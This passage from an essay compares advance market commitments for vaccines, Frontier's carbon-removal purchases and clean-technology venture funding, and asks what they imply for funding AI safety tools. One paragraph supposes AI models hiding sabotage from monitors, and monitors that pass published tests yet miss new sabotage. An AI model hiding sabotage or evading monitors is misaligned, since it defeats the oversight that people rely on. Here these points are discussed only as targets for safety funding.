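The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) is more critical. A pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000, so the main obstacle was price, not research. MSF's *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) calculates that 82% of the $1.5 billion went to Pfizer and GSK. Both companies expanded their factories cautiously, and shortages from 2012 to 2014 delayed the vaccine in 23 countries. MSF thinks a lower price would still have attracted manufacturers.

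Kremer and colleagues partly agree, since both companies kept selling when the price fell to $2.90. But donors didn't know that in advance, and offering too little could have led to far more deaths than offering too much. They estimate that $3.50 was the better offer even if there was only a 4% chance that the companies would refuse $2.

Frontier applies the same idea to removing carbon dioxide from the air. A group of companies started it in 2022, planning to buy $1 billion of carbon removal by 2030. In June 2026 its buyers, which now include Anthropic, added $915 million (Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026)). By October it had contracted to buy 1.84 million tons for $679 million, or about $370 a ton, and suppliers had delivered 91,837 tons, 5% of the total (Frontier's *Progress* (2026)).

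The number of carbon removal companies has grown from about a dozen to hundreds since 2022. Frontier probably contributed, but more than 350 other corporate buyers also entered the market, and several governments passed laws to create demand. In 2024, Frontier thought it was too early to say for sure whether it was helping. Its purchases can't support the industry for long, since removing carbon on a useful scale would cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Frontier now asks every supplier to show that demand from laws or government purchases is likely to fund the work after its contracts end.

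### Which lessons carry over to AI safety

Results in global health support the claim that creating demand can matter more than supplying capital. Bayer, Merck, Pfizer and GSK needed a reason to make more of a product for people who couldn't pay much, not a philanthropist's capital. During the clean-technology boom, however, demand for cheap clean power didn't save companies with new kinds of solar panel, so a promise to buy has to specify the quality that the funder cares about.

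A volume guarantee could suit monitoring software because an extra subscription costs almost nothing to supply. In the earlier example, a business didn't buy monitoring because it cost $40,000 a year and saved the business only $10,000. Suppose the software company needs $4 million a year. It could sell 100 subscriptions at $40,000 or 500 at $8,000, but it won't risk the lower price unless it knows it will have 500 customers. If donors guaranteed 500 subscriptions and businesses bought only 400, the donors would pay $800,000 for the other 100. Each subscription in the example prevented $260,000 of expected harm a year, so 400 would prevent $104 million. But if nobody subscribed, the donors would owe the full $4 million, so a donor with $1 million would need partners.

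Donors would find it harder to buy something that nobody has invented, such as a monitor that reliably catches a model hiding sabotage. The vaccine commitment is good evidence that a promise to buy can get companies to build factories, but software doesn't need factories. The monitor would need research, and the commitment is poor evidence that a promise speeds that up. Donors would also have to say in advance what counts as success. A trial can show whether a vaccine protects children, but a monitor trained to pass a published test could still miss new kinds of sabotage. Donors could keep the test secret and change it for each new generation of models. Kremer and colleagues also warn that companies lobby for specifications that fit their own products, and safety startups would have the same reason to do so.

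The losses on solar and biofuel companies are a poor guide to the monitoring company's potential returns. The monitoring company is more like Nest, because it needs no factory and can find out within months whether customers want its product. OpenAI's interest in Goodfire suggests that large AI companies may buy safety startups, as drug companies buy biotech firms. The losses from the boom are more relevant to hardware that verifies where AI runs, because this takes years to develop, needs manufacturing and depends on a few government buyers. An ordinary venture fund would probably give up on it before it could earn a return.

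Investors also drew some clean-technology companies toward software when they moved their money away from new materials after 2010. Gaddy and colleagues say it would be a mistake to conclude that every clean-technology company should focus on software, because software alone can't replace the world's energy systems. An AI safety field that depended on venture funds could make a similar mistake and produce many monitoring tools but little alignment theory. It could also shrink as quickly as clean technology did if its first companies lost money.

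AI safety funds could adopt the practice of writing down the counterfactual in advance almost unchanged. Before each decision, a fund could ask a few ordinary investors how likely the company is to raise its round elsewhere, then check six months later whether the companies it turned down had raised the money. Dozens of forecasts would show whether the fund can tell which teams need its money. The test doesn't require measuring safety, which is a great advantage in a field that can't count the catastrophes it has prevented. But this also means a good result would show only that the fund's money was needed, and the fund would still have to judge whether the work was useful.

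Time may be the biggest difference between these fields and AI safety. Economists turned the idea of a vaccine commitment into a detailed proposal in 2005. Donors pledged the money in 2007, the programme opened in 2009, and the first supplier from a developing country qualified in 2019. Acumen waited about a decade to sell an investment in d.light. The implant guarantees moved much faster, from a first agreement in 2012 to over five million implants bought in 2013, because manufacturers already knew how to make the product. Donors who expect very capable AI within a few years could offer similar guarantees for monitoring tools already on sale, but a prize for a tool that takes ten years to invent would probably produce it too late.
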